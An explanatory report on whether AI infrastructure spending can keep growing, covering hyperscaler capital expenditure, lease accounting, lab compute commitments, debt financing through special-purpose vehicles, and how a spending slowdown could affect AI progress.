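# Can AI investment keep growing, and what would a spending downturn do to AI progress?

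## What is being bought, who pays for it, and why does it matter to AI progress?

Investment in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly goes to data centres, which house thousands of specialised chips and the networking, cooling and power equipment they need. Companies use the chips to develop AI models and run them for customers. This spending is now large enough to show in national accounts. In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, Klein (2026) reported that American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells was equivalent to 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, roughly double the 1.3% average between 2009 and 2024. Some of that equipment is unrelated to AI, but the speed of the rise since the end of 2024 is hard to explain without AI.

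Whether such spending can keep growing matters for AI as well as for finance, because developers have built their most capable models with ever more computing power, which someone has to pay for.

About a quarter of the cost of a new data centre goes on the building and three quarters on the equipment inside, according to a rule of thumb in *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The split matters because a building can last for decades, while the chips may lose their value quickly as newer ones overtake them. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised this worry in a November 2026 speech quoted in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026).

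### The chain of payment

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has compared the AI industry to a five-layer cake (The Week, *The AI bubble*). From bottom to top, the layers are electric power, chips, data centres, AI models and the software through which people use the models. Most of the investors' money enters in the middle.

Suppose a life insurer buys a bond from a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large cloud data centres. The main hyperscalers are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta, and lists often include Oracle. As a rule of thumb, the hyperscaler spends about 75 cents of each borrowed dollar on chips and other equipment and 25 cents on the building. A good part of the 75 cents goes to Nvidia, which designs about 80% of AI chips and pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Once the data centre is running, the hyperscaler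 rents capacity to a frontier lab, a developer of the most capable models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The lab trains its models on the rented chips and sells access to the models, for example by charging private users a monthly subscription or charging companies by volume when they build the models into their own products.

This money has to be repaid from what the lab's customers spend. The lab uses that revenue to pay its rent, the hyperscaler uses the rent to pay interest, and the insurer gets its dollar back plus a return. Most of the income comes years after the spending, so everyone in the chain is relying on customers the lab does not yet have.

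Hyperscalers can bridge that gap with profits from advertising, shopping or office software, and until recently they paid for most of their building that way. Neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out, lack those profits. Anthropic committed about $45 billion to one neocloud, Nscale, and about $35 billion to another, Lambda, in 2026, according to IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026). But a neocloud must build and equip each site before it earns anything from it, mostly with outside funding. In the same article, Martina Raveni, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, points out that "a large revenue backlog is not cash". If lenders pull back, the neocloud may never build the capacity and so never collect the revenue.

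In practice, some companies occupy several links in this chain. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres, develops models through its DeepMind laboratory and sells the finished product, Gemini. The labs are also expanding into other parts of the chain, and Klein even writes that they are becoming hyperscalers themselves.

Some of the money also goes round in a circle. A chip maker or hyperscaler buys shares in a lab or a neocloud, which spends the proceeds on that same supplier's chips or computing capacity. The supplier books a sale, though no outside customer has paid for anything. Barr put the total of these investments at over $100 billion. They are small relative to the suppliers' balance sheets but critical to the firms that receive them. In the speech that Richter excerpts, Barr concluded that the smaller firms will eventually have to replace their suppliers' money with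 revenue from customers.

### Reading the accounts

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, $7.5 billion of it on equipment and $2.5 billion on the building. This is capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on assets that will last for years. The company's electricity bill and engineers' wages, perhaps $1 billion a year, are operating expenses, which it deducts in full from its profit in the year it incurs them.

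The company spreads the $10 billion cost over the expected life of the assets instead of charging it all against one year's profit. The yearly charge is called depreciation. If the equipment lasts five years and the building twenty-five, depreciation is $1.6 billion a year ($1.5 billion for the equipment and $0.1 billion for the building). These lifetimes are estimates. If the chips turn out to be useful for only three years, the yearly charge for equipment rises from $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, and reported profit falls by $1 billion a year even though the company has spent no more cash.

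Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus capex. It ignores depreciation. If the company's operations generate $8 billion in the year that it builds the data centre, its free cash flow is minus $2 billion, and it must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the difference. Its profit for the same year, before interest and tax and with no other assets to write down, is $6.4 billion, so a reader who looks only at profit will miss the strain. In 2026, the commitments of the five largest hyperscalers were outpacing both their earnings and their free cash flow, according to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026).

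A company can also avoid the $10 billion outlay by having a separate company, set up for the purpose, borrow the money and build the data centre. It then leases the data centre for, say, $1.5 billion a year. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) explains that this replaces upfront capex with years of operating expenses and keeps most of the debt off the hyperscaler's own balance sheet. A hyperscaler's reported capex can therefore fall while the number of chips it can use keeps rising, so anyone looking for a downturn has to count what the separate companies buy as well.

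The labs tend to report their sales as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, because most of them are too young and growing too fast for annual figures to be of much use. A lab that sold $500 million of services in December has a run rate of $6 billion. If its monthly sales rose in equal steps from $100 million in January, it sold only $3.6 billion over the year. Run rates are unaudited and rest on the assumption that current customers will stay.

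A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until the borrower repays. If a company's bond will pay $105 in one year, it yields 5% to a buyer who pays $100 for it and about 7.1% to a buyer who pays $98. When the price falls, the yield rises, and so does the interest the company would have to offer on new debt. The credit spread is the part of the yield above a safe benchmark. If the US government pays 4% to borrow for a year, the spread on this bond is 1 percentage point, or 100 basis points, at a price of $100 and about 310 basis points at $98.

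Spreads reflect how risky lenders think a loan is. In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues reported that private loans (loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers) had an average spread of 6.2 percentage points for AI companies and 6.1 for other borrowers. Lenders were therefore treating AI companies as ordinary borrowers, while shareholders were paying prices that implied outsized profits. Either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating future cash flows. The later BIS annual report noted that spreads had begun to widen for some AI firms.

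### Why computing power matters to AI progress

Computing power, or "compute", feeds into the quality of AI models by three routes.

Spending affects AI progress most directly through the size of the training run. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model does well on a huge body of examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Ten thousand chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. With a larger budget, a developer can train a larger model or train it on more data, and over the past decade models have tended to improve as budgets grew.

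Labs also use compute for experiments. Before starting a long and expensive training run, researchers test many ideas at smaller scale. The ideas that work add to algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. For a given result, halving the operations needed is worth as much as doubling the number of chips.

The last route is to use more computation after training, when the model answers a question. The model can work through intermediate steps, attempt several solutions and check them against one another. This often improves answers to hard problems, but it makes each answer more expensive to produce. It also uses chips that the lab could otherwise use for training runs, experiments or its ordinary paying customers.

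All of this draws on the compute stock, the total computing power of the AI chips in service. The stock can still grow when companies add less in a year than they did the year before, but it grows more slowly. If the stock starts at 100 units and companies add 50 in the first year, it grows by 50% to 150. If they add 40 the next year and retire 10 old ones, it grows by 20% to 180.

Researchers disagree about how closely AI capability follows compute. A common measure of capability is the time horizon, popularised by the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI model completes at a given success rate. An AI model with a one-hour horizon at 50% succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a simple model in which the horizon depends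 on training compute and algorithms, and improving the algorithms requires experiments that also use compute. Compute and horizons have both grown at steady rates, which under this model implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute's growth rate halved, a horizon that had been doubling every six months would take a year to double.

This result assumes that AI systems will not speed up AI research on their own without more chips, an assumption the note describes as contestable. Compute has also grown alongside much else, including the number of researchers and the money to pay them, so a trend over time cannot isolate the effect of compute. The note therefore also compares models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in one family share most of their design and differ mainly in scale, so this comparison comes closer to isolating that effect.

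*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that better methods would make up for a shortage of chips. Some improvements help only at large scale. Imagine a method that saves nothing on a small training run but nine tenths of the operations on a very large one. As training runs grow each year, measured efficiency would rise steadily even if nobody invented anything after the first year. The paper's analysis suggests that much of the measured progress may be of this sort, resulting more from growing compute than from a stream of separate discoveries. It also shows that the same history can look like unlimited progress or none at all, depending on which older method is used as the reference. The evidence concerns the main training phase of language models, and the conclusion is tentative. If it is right, slower growth in compute would slow AI progress through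 both smaller training runs and weaker gains from better methods.

### Three events that go by the name of a bust

People who predict an AI "bust" may mean any of three events. Spending could grow more slowly, it could fall from one year to the next (a "spending downturn"), or share and bond prices could fall. The invented figures below show each event happening without the other two.

| Event | Spending in years 1, 2 and 3 ($ billion) | Growth in years 2 and 3 | Share price in years 1, 2 and 3 ($) |
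|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | 100, 160, 200 | +60%, +25% | 50, 60, 70 |
| Falling spending | 100, 160, 130 | +60%, −19% | 50, 60, 70 |
| Falling asset prices | 100, 160, 256 | +60%, +60% | 50, 60, 40 |

The middle row can happen because shareholders sometimes reward a company for spending less, which leaves more cash for them. Something like the bottom row has happened to CoreWeave. Its shares had lost about a third of their value since the start of 2026, according to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. CoreWeave planned capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion that year, and its revenue more than doubled, according to IT-Online.

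One of these events can lead to another, but it need not. The BIS annual report describes how disappointing returns could make investors suddenly withdraw financing and turn the boom into a long slump in investment. Barr also distinguished two effects on the wider economy. Lower investment reduces output directly, while the loss of wealth makes consumers, and perhaps businesses, spend less. A fall in share prices leaves existing chips in place, so it affects AI progress only if it changes what companies can raise or choose to spend. That will happen sooner at a neocloud that depends on borrowing than at a hyperscaler with large profits elsewhere. Even without a downturn or a crash, a drop in growth from 60% to 25% may matter a good deal if capability depends on the growth rate of compute.

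"Bubble", in its neutral sense, means prices or spending that later returns do not justify. Bubbles can form around real breakthroughs such as the canals, the railways and the internet, which the BIS annual report counts among the booms that drew in more capital than commercial returns could ultimately support. They can also form without foolish investors. *The AI investment race*, a paper on the BIS's website, models firms that commit too much because they are competing for a few dominant positions, which leaves the whole sector exposed if revenue disappoints. The excess in that model is in spending, regardless of share prices.

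Barr acknowledged that AI might vastly improve productivity and still not repay its investors when they expect it to. If a company buys $10 billion of chips with a useful life of five years and doesn't find customers until the seventh year, it loses its money however good the models are by then.

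## How fast has spending on AI grown?

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital assets in 2025 and expect to spend about $740 billion in 2026, a rise of roughly 80%. The table gives each company's capital expenditure by calendar year, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Amazon | Microsoft | Alphabet | Meta | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 58 | 28 | 31 | 32 | 150 | – |
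| 2023 | 48 | 41 | 32 | 28 | 150 | 0% |
| 2024 | 78 | 76 | 53 | 39 | 245 | +64% |
| 2025 | 128 | 118 | 91 | 72 | 410 | +67% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 220 | 170 | 195–205 | up to 145 | about 740 | about +80% |

The figures up to 2024, and Meta's for 2025, come from the companies' published accounts. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. Amazon's 2025 total comes from Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*, and Alphabet's from *Alphabet Forecasts 97% CapEx Surge to $175–185B for AI Buildout, Shares Fall*. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its entries are sums of four quarters. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in April 2026 that a forecast of $190 billion for 2026 was 61% above the year before. That implies $118 billion for 2025, which is consistent with the sum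 used here. The $740 billion total for 2026 comes from the *Financial Times*, as relayed by Finance.ua.

Total spending was flat in 2023 because Amazon spent less on the warehouses and delivery network it had expanded during the pandemic. Microsoft's spending rose by 45% that year. Total spending has grown almost fivefold in the three years since, an average of about 70% a year.

Spending also sped up during 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet together spent about $112 billion in the first quarter, based on figures in Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026), and about $172 billion in the third. With Meta included, the third-quarter total was $207 billion, up 83% from $113 billion a year earlier.

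Amazon accounts for about $42 billion of that $94 billion increase. It spent $34.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025), and $75.8 billion a year later. (Some reports give $77.3 billion for the later quarter. The figures probably differ because Amazon also publishes one that subtracts incentives and the proceeds of equipment sales.) The other three companies' combined spending grew by about two-thirds.

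### Plans for 2027

Companies have so far mostly said that their spending will rise in 2027, without saying by how much. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects capital expenditure to be "meaningfully more" than in 2026, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Microsoft expects its spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expects a significant increase and has promised details with the fourth-quarter results.

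聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026), a Taiwanese report, gives a figure of more than $300 billion for Alphabet's spending in 2027, but Ashkenazi's quoted words contain no number. If Alphabet did spend $300 billion, it would add about $100 billion in 2027, close to what it is adding in 2026, but its growth rate would fall from around 120% to around 50%. All four companies together would have to spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027 to grow by another 80%, and nearly $1.2 trillion to grow by even 60%.

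Recent forecasts have tended to be too low. In October 2025, analysts expected Alphabet to spend about $81 billion that year (CNA, 2025), and it spent $91 billion. Earlier forecasts for 2026 were about $120 billion, but the company gave guidance of $175 billion to $185 billion in February and had raised it to $195 billion to $205 billion by July. Amazon initially planned to spend $200 billion in 2026 and raised that to $220 billion. This record is weak evidence about 2027 because it covers a short period of rapid growth and some of the increases reflect higher prices.

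The table does not include Oracle or SpaceX. Oracle spent about $7 billion in its financial year to May 2024 and $21 billion in the following one. In December 2025 it forecast about $50 billion for the year to May 2026. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, expects to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee. The 2027 figure is more than any hyperscaler plans to spend in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that SpaceX raised $86 billion when it sold shares to the public in June, which is less than a third of the planned 2027 spending. The only source used here for the 2027 plan is one second-hand report, and the plan is best read as an intention.

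### What the totals hide

Press reports can disagree even about which period a forecast covers. In October 2026 Microsoft forecast capital expenditure of about $170 billion. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, took the forecast to be for calendar 2026, while 聯合新聞網 assigned it to the financial year ending in June 2027 in one paragraph and to calendar 2027 in another.

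The $170 billion figure for Microsoft's spending covers calendar year 2026, not the financial year to June 2027. According to its earnings calls, the company spent $31.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $41 billion in the second and $45.2 billion in the third, for a total of $118 billion. Hood said on the October call that the fourth quarter would exceed $50 billion, which brings the calendar year to about $170 billion. The financial year should exceed $190 billion, because its first two quarters add up to more than $95 billion and Hood expects spending to accelerate in the other two. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the call, also describes the $170 billion as a calendar-year figure.

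Leases create a larger distortion. Accountants treat a finance lease much like a purchase on credit, and Microsoft includes the full value of such leases in its capital expenditure when they begin. Operating leases count as rent and are excluded. The classification depends partly on how much of the asset's life the lease covers. For example, a 15-year lease on a building is a finance lease if Microsoft expects the building to last 15 years, but may be an operating lease if it expects the building to last 25 years, since the lease would then cover only 60% of the building's life.

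Microsoft made this change in July 2026, when it extended the expected life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. Its capital expenditure forecast for calendar 2026 fell from about $190 billion to about $175 billion, although its investment plans stayed the same, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Soars After Results* (2026). Adding the $15 billion back to the current forecast gives $185 billion and raises Microsoft's growth for the year from 44% to 57%. The effect will continue, because the new policy keeps a larger share of future leases out of capital expenditure, and Microsoft had signed data-centre leases worth $329.1 billion that had yet to begin, according to CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise* (2026).

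The mix of spending also changes. Microsoft's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was about 30% higher than a year earlier, a modest rise compared with Amazon's. Finance leases, which are included in that total, fell from $11.1 billion (Converge Digest) to $7.4 billion, and spending without them rose by 59%. The share of the total going to short-lived assets, mainly processors, rose from about half to about three-quarters, so Microsoft spent around $34 billion on them, compared with about $17 billion a year earlier. This near-doubling is a more useful measure for judging growth in computing power than the 30% rise in total spending.

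These adjustments may account for most of the apparent slowdown outside Amazon. In the third quarter of 2025, capital expenditure at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was 88% higher than a year earlier, according to a Bespoke Investment Group calculation quoted by CNA. A year later, the three companies' spending was growing by about two-thirds. Late deliveries reduced spending in that later quarter by roughly $5 billion. If Microsoft's accounting change reduced it by about another $7.5 billion, half of the change's effect on the 2026 forecast, then growth would have been a little over 80% without the two reductions.

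Rising prices, on the other hand, inflate the totals. Hood attributed about $25 billion of the $190 billion that Microsoft forecast in April to higher prices for memory chips and other components. Without that $25 billion, Microsoft's planned growth would have been 40% instead of 61%. Jassy said the cost of memory was the main reason for Amazon's increase from $200 billion to $220 billion. If prices accounted for all of Amazon's increase, the two companies would be paying about $45 billion extra for equipment they had already planned to buy. Subtracting that from the $740 billion reduces the four companies' growth in 2026 from 80% to about 70%. The true effect is probably bigger, since Alphabet and Meta need memory too.

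Finally, some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon's $220 billion includes spending on robots and satellites, although most of it goes to AI. None of the companies publishes an exact breakdown of AI and other spending, and general-purpose servers can be used for both. Non-AI spending made up a larger share of the total in 2022 and 2023, so AI spending has almost certainly grown faster than the totals in the table.

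### Why Microsoft and Alphabet spent less than expected

Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, less than the $50 billion it had forecast and the $50.7 billion analysts expected. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion, against an expected $55.1 billion.

Microsoft blamed its suppliers. It rents some of its computing capacity from other companies, including the neoclouds Nebius and CoreWeave, and Hood said some of this capacity had arrived late. She said the delays involved companies that rent out GPUs, the processors most often used for AI. Microsoft now expects the missing capacity in the first half of 2027.

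The figures are consistent with that account. Microsoft lowered its forecast for the calendar year by $5 billion, almost exactly the third-quarter shortfall, and raised its expectations for the following half-year. A company losing confidence in AI would be more likely to reduce later spending as well. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%, and Hood said demand still exceeded supply. Still, the explanation comes from Microsoft and has yet to be checked against the next two quarters' figures.

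The reason for Alphabet's shortfall is less clear. It kept its forecast for the year at $195 billion to $205 billion, which suggests it delayed spending rather than cut it. Amazon spent about $20 billion more than analysts had estimated, much more than any amount these two companies held back out of caution.

When deliveries are late, a company with money and willing customers can still fail to get computing power on time. A quarter of weak spending is therefore hard to interpret until the company says what it expects to buy next.

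### What the labs spend on compute

Frontier labs rent most of their computing power, so their spending appears largely as operating expenses. The best evidence comes from the prospectus Anthropic made public in October 2026 for its initial public offering (IPO).

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the first half of 2025. It spent $5.6 billion of that in the second quarter, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). That leaves about $3.35 billion for the first quarter, so spending grew by two-thirds from the first quarter to the second.

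Most of this went on developing and using AI inside the company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) assigns $2.38 billion of the half-year bill to paying customers, at most $640 million to free users, and the remaining $5.93 billion or more to training, research and internal use. The last two amounts are the outlet's estimates. Anthropic says customer demand exceeded its available compute throughout the period, so it might have spent more on serving customers with more chips.

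Anthropic's future computing commitments are harder to add up. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that the prospectus blacks out the total. Published estimates range from $518 billion to about $800 billion because they use different versions of the prospectus and count different things.

The lowest estimate is also the easiest to take apart. Reuters obtained a confidential draft in September, and its report, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), lists the sums by partner:

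| Partner | Amount in the September draft ($ billion) | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least 111.1 | Payable regardless of use |
| Amazon | at least 110 | Payable regardless of use |
| Microsoft | at least 31.4 | Non-cancellable unless Microsoft breaches the contract |
| Broadcom | about 161.2 | Equipment leases, largely non-cancellable |
| xAI | up to 84.5 | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |
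| AMD | over 20 | Expected supply of computing capacity |

The first four add up to about $414 billion, or 80% of the total. That matches the share Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The Google and Amazon deals are take-or-pay contracts, so Anthropic pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. If Anthropic buys less than $110 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it must make up the difference, according to Mint's *Explained*. The xAI deal is much looser, so adding it to the others counts an option as an obligation.

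By the time the public version appeared, Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft had risen to $44.9 billion, and its deals with SpaceX, xAI's owner, to as much as $120.5 billion. UA.News, citing *Fortune*, puts the total at $542 billion to $567 billion. Of this, $417 billion covers agreements that begin in 2026 and 2027, and the rest is for capacity that Anthropic expects between 2028 and 2031. MarketWatch's estimate is up to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK warns against reading it as a fixed liability because it includes potential spending under arrangements with different terms.

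Anthropic has planned for far more compute than it uses now. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $22 billion a year.

OpenAI's figures are projections, with less public evidence behind them. Press reports have put its expected compute spending through 2030 at about $600 billion, then $750 billion and later $856 billion. Spread over five years, the last figure would average about $171 billion a year, roughly Microsoft's capital expenditure in 2026. These projections reflect how much compute OpenAI hopes to use. They don't commit it to spending the money, some of which depends on revenue it has yet to earn.

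Adding these amounts to the hyperscalers' capital expenditure would count some spending twice. Suppose Amazon spends $10 billion on a data centre and Anthropic rents it for $2.5 billion a year over five years. Together they would report $22.5 billion of spending, but only one $10 billion data centre would exist. Amazon has in fact built a campus called Rainier to train and run Anthropic's models. Amazon's capital expenditure already includes the chips there, and Anthropic's later payments help cover their cost.

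The overlap is incomplete, however. Anthropic has begun to lease chips directly, while other companies provide the land and power and run the data centres day to day. One five-year lease requires payments of $125.2 billion before interest. Equipment leased this way may never appear in the accounts of the four hyperscalers, and SpaceX's data centres do not appear there either. As labs make more such arrangements, the total for the four companies will exclude a growing share of the chips in use.

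### From dollars to computing power

Physical measures avoid some of these accounting problems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers, or large clusters of AI chips, that operated between 2019 and 2025. The computing performance of the leading clusters grew about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, because the number of chips per cluster and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year.

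The cost of the hardware in these clusters grew 1.9-fold a year, and their power needs doubled every year. Dividing the growth in performance by the growth in cost suggests that a dollar bought about 30% more computing power each year. The largest cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts. If the trends continued, the leading cluster of 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts.

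This record is longer, but it describes only the largest machines, and the dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. A company can also build a bigger cluster without buying more chips, by moving the ones it has to one place. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the total compute stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling roughly every seven months.

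The four companies' capital expenditure grew by only about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. The stock of computing power grew faster, partly because chips improved. The companies also moved money from warehouses and ordinary servers to AI equipment, so spending on AI chips grew faster than total capital expenditure. In addition, the stock started small, so new purchases increased it by a large percentage. If a company has 10 units of computing power and buys 20 more each year, its stock triples in the first year and grows by two-thirds in the second, even though its spending is the same in both years. Some of the early growth in the stock came from this effect and cannot be repeated from a larger base.

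Electric power is a useful check on the dollar figures because rising memory prices don't inflate it. Amazon reported in October 2025 that it had added more than 3.8 gigawatts of capacity in 12 months. That is about a dozen times the power the Colossus cluster required in March 2025, although Amazon uses some of its capacity for ordinary cloud computing. Growth in megawatts understates growth in computing power, however, because newer chips do more work per watt.

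*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., Epoch AI, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had also grown quickly, by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. This estimate counts only the share of the hardware's useful life spent on each model, since a lab can reuse the chips for the next one. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Training costs grew faster than the hardware cost of leading clusters, which is possible because developers can also run the same cluster for longer.

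These trends give a rough idea of how much more computing power the four companies might buy in 2026. If they spend 80% more and each dollar buys 30% more computing power, they would buy about 2.3 times as much as in 2025. If higher component prices cancel the 30% gain, they would buy only 1.8 times as much.

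## Where does the money come from?

The hyperscalers used to pay for almost all of their data centres with cash from their existing businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, that cash fell well short at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon. According to press accounts, their combined free cash flow was about minus $45 billion, compared with plus $36 billion a year earlier. Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive.

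The year-earlier figure agrees with the companies' own accounts, which show about $24.5 billion for Alphabet, $10.6 billion for Meta and roughly $1 billion for Amazon. The 2026 figure is a little odd, because capital expenditure at the three companies rose by about $84 billion over the year while free cash flow fell by $81 billion. Cash from operations would therefore have grown by only about $3 billion, which is very little for companies whose sales are growing fast. The timing of tax bills and supplier payments may explain this, since it can move one quarter's cash flow by billions of dollars.

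The same squeeze appears over a longer period. Capital expenditure by the big four and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, according to *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). The paper projects over $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis looked at ten large technology companies, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). From late 2024 to mid-2026, the data-centre builders among them invested an average of $196 billion a quarter, on a measure that seems to cover more than capital expenditure, while their operations brought in $198 billion. They also took on about $30 billion of net new debt a quarter, about nine times as much as in an earlier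 period, and halved the share of operating cash they paid out to shareholders.

The chip makers in the same study took in $41 billion a quarter, invested only $23 billion and were paying off debt. Cash has been moving from the companies that build data centres to their suppliers, and some of those suppliers now use their financial strength to help customers borrow.

### Bonds

The simplest way to raise outside money is a corporate bond. An insurer that lends Amazon $100 million for a data centre has a claim on Amazon as a whole. If the data centre stands empty, Amazon still has to pay the insurer from its shopping and ordinary cloud computing income, so Amazon's shareholders bear the loss. The insurer loses money only if all of Amazon's businesses cannot cover the debt, or if it has to sell the bond early at a lower price.

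Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle raised $194 billion through bonds in the first half of 2026, compared with about $108 billion in all of 2025, according to The Business Times' *The perverse effects of the AI investment boom* (2026). Alphabet sold a 100-year bond. By late November, the hyperscalers had raised more than $300 billion in nine currencies, according to a Bloomberg count in Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*.

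This borrowing has not yet made the companies look heavily indebted. Across the ten companies in the St. Louis study, debt as a share of assets fell from nearly 30% in 2023 to about 25% in early 2026, because assets grew faster than debt. The share was about 34% for other listed American companies. But the study leaves out future lease payments and purchase commitments, which have grown faster than debt.

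### Leases and guarantees

US accounting rules put a lease on the balance sheet only once the tenant can use the asset, as Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* explains. If Microsoft signs a lease in 2026 on a building that will open in 2028, the commitment appears only in a footnote until 2028, even though Microsoft cannot simply cancel it.

In February 2026 the rating agency Moody's counted $969 billion of lease commitments at the five largest hyperscalers, according to GlobeSt (2026). More than two-thirds of that was for leases that had not begun. The total equaled 113% of the companies' debt, as Moody's measures it.

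If demand disappoints, the tenant bears the loss until the lease ends, because it owes rent on a building it doesn't need. After that, the landlord bears it. Leases have become shorter, which shifts more of this risk to landlords. Hyperscale leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, while newer ones run for four to six years before the first renewal, according to the property news site Bisnow. The shorter term matches the life of the chips, but the building will last for decades, and the landlord is promised only a few years of rent. Few lenders will finance construction on those terms.

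Tenants get around this with a residual value guarantee. If the tenant leaves and the building is then worth less than an agreed sum, the tenant pays the landlord the difference. In effect, the tenant has promised either to renew the lease or to pay roughly as much to leave.

Neither promise has to count as a liability. Fortune (2026) explains that a company records the rent for a renewal period only if renewal is "reasonably certain", which means a likelihood above about 70%. It records a payment under the guarantee only if the payment is probable. Both can fall below their thresholds at once. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of renewing and, if it leaves, there is a 50% chance that the building will be worth less than the guaranteed value. The chance of a guarantee payment is then 20%, so the company records neither the rent nor the payment, although there is an 80% chance that it will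 owe one of them, and either may cost billions.

The landlord is often a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one project and borrows against it. If the project fails, the vehicle's owners lose their money first, and its lenders bear any remaining loss. The lenders can seize the building but usually have no claim on the other assets of the people who set the vehicle up. Meta has an arrangement of this kind at its Louisiana campus. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Meta owes rent for the buildings and also guarantees their value when it leaves. Meta could have to pay both, but it has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment "not probable".

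### One project, from lease to default

Suppose a developer wants to build a data centre that costs $1 billion, excluding chips. A young AI lab signs a 15-year lease at $90 million a year, starting when the building opens. The developer could not borrow much on its own reputation, but it can show a bank the lease.

The developer sets up a special-purpose vehicle to hold the land, the lease and the debt. The developer and its partners put in $200 million, and banks lend the other $800 million in stages as construction advances. The banks face the risk of delay during construction, because if the building opens late, the rent starts late while interest on the loan keeps adding up.

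Once the building opens, the vehicle sells $800 million of bonds and repays the banks. A life insurer buys $600 million of senior bonds, which pay 6% and have first claim on the building. A private credit fund, which lends its investors' money directly to companies, buys $200 million of junior bonds. These pay 9% because the fund gets nothing from a sale of the building until the insurer has been repaid. The $90 million of rent covers $36 million of interest on the senior bonds and $18 million on the junior ones, and leaves $36 million for the owners.

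In the third year the lab runs out of money and stops paying rent. The vehicle cannot pay its interest, so the bondholders take over the building. Other labs are in trouble too, and the building sells for $500 million. The table shows who loses what, in millions of dollars, assuming the vehicle has not repaid any of the bonds. The last column also assumes that a hyperscaler had promised the building would sell for at least $800 million.

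| Party | Money put in | Loss without a guarantee | Loss with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and partners | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Private credit fund | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Life insurer | 600 | 100 | 0 |
| Hyperscaler | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

The guarantee moves $300 million of losses from the bondholders to the hyperscaler without changing the total. The banks lose nothing in either case because money from the bonds repaid them before the default. If the lab had failed during construction, the banks would have been left with a loan on a half-finished building.

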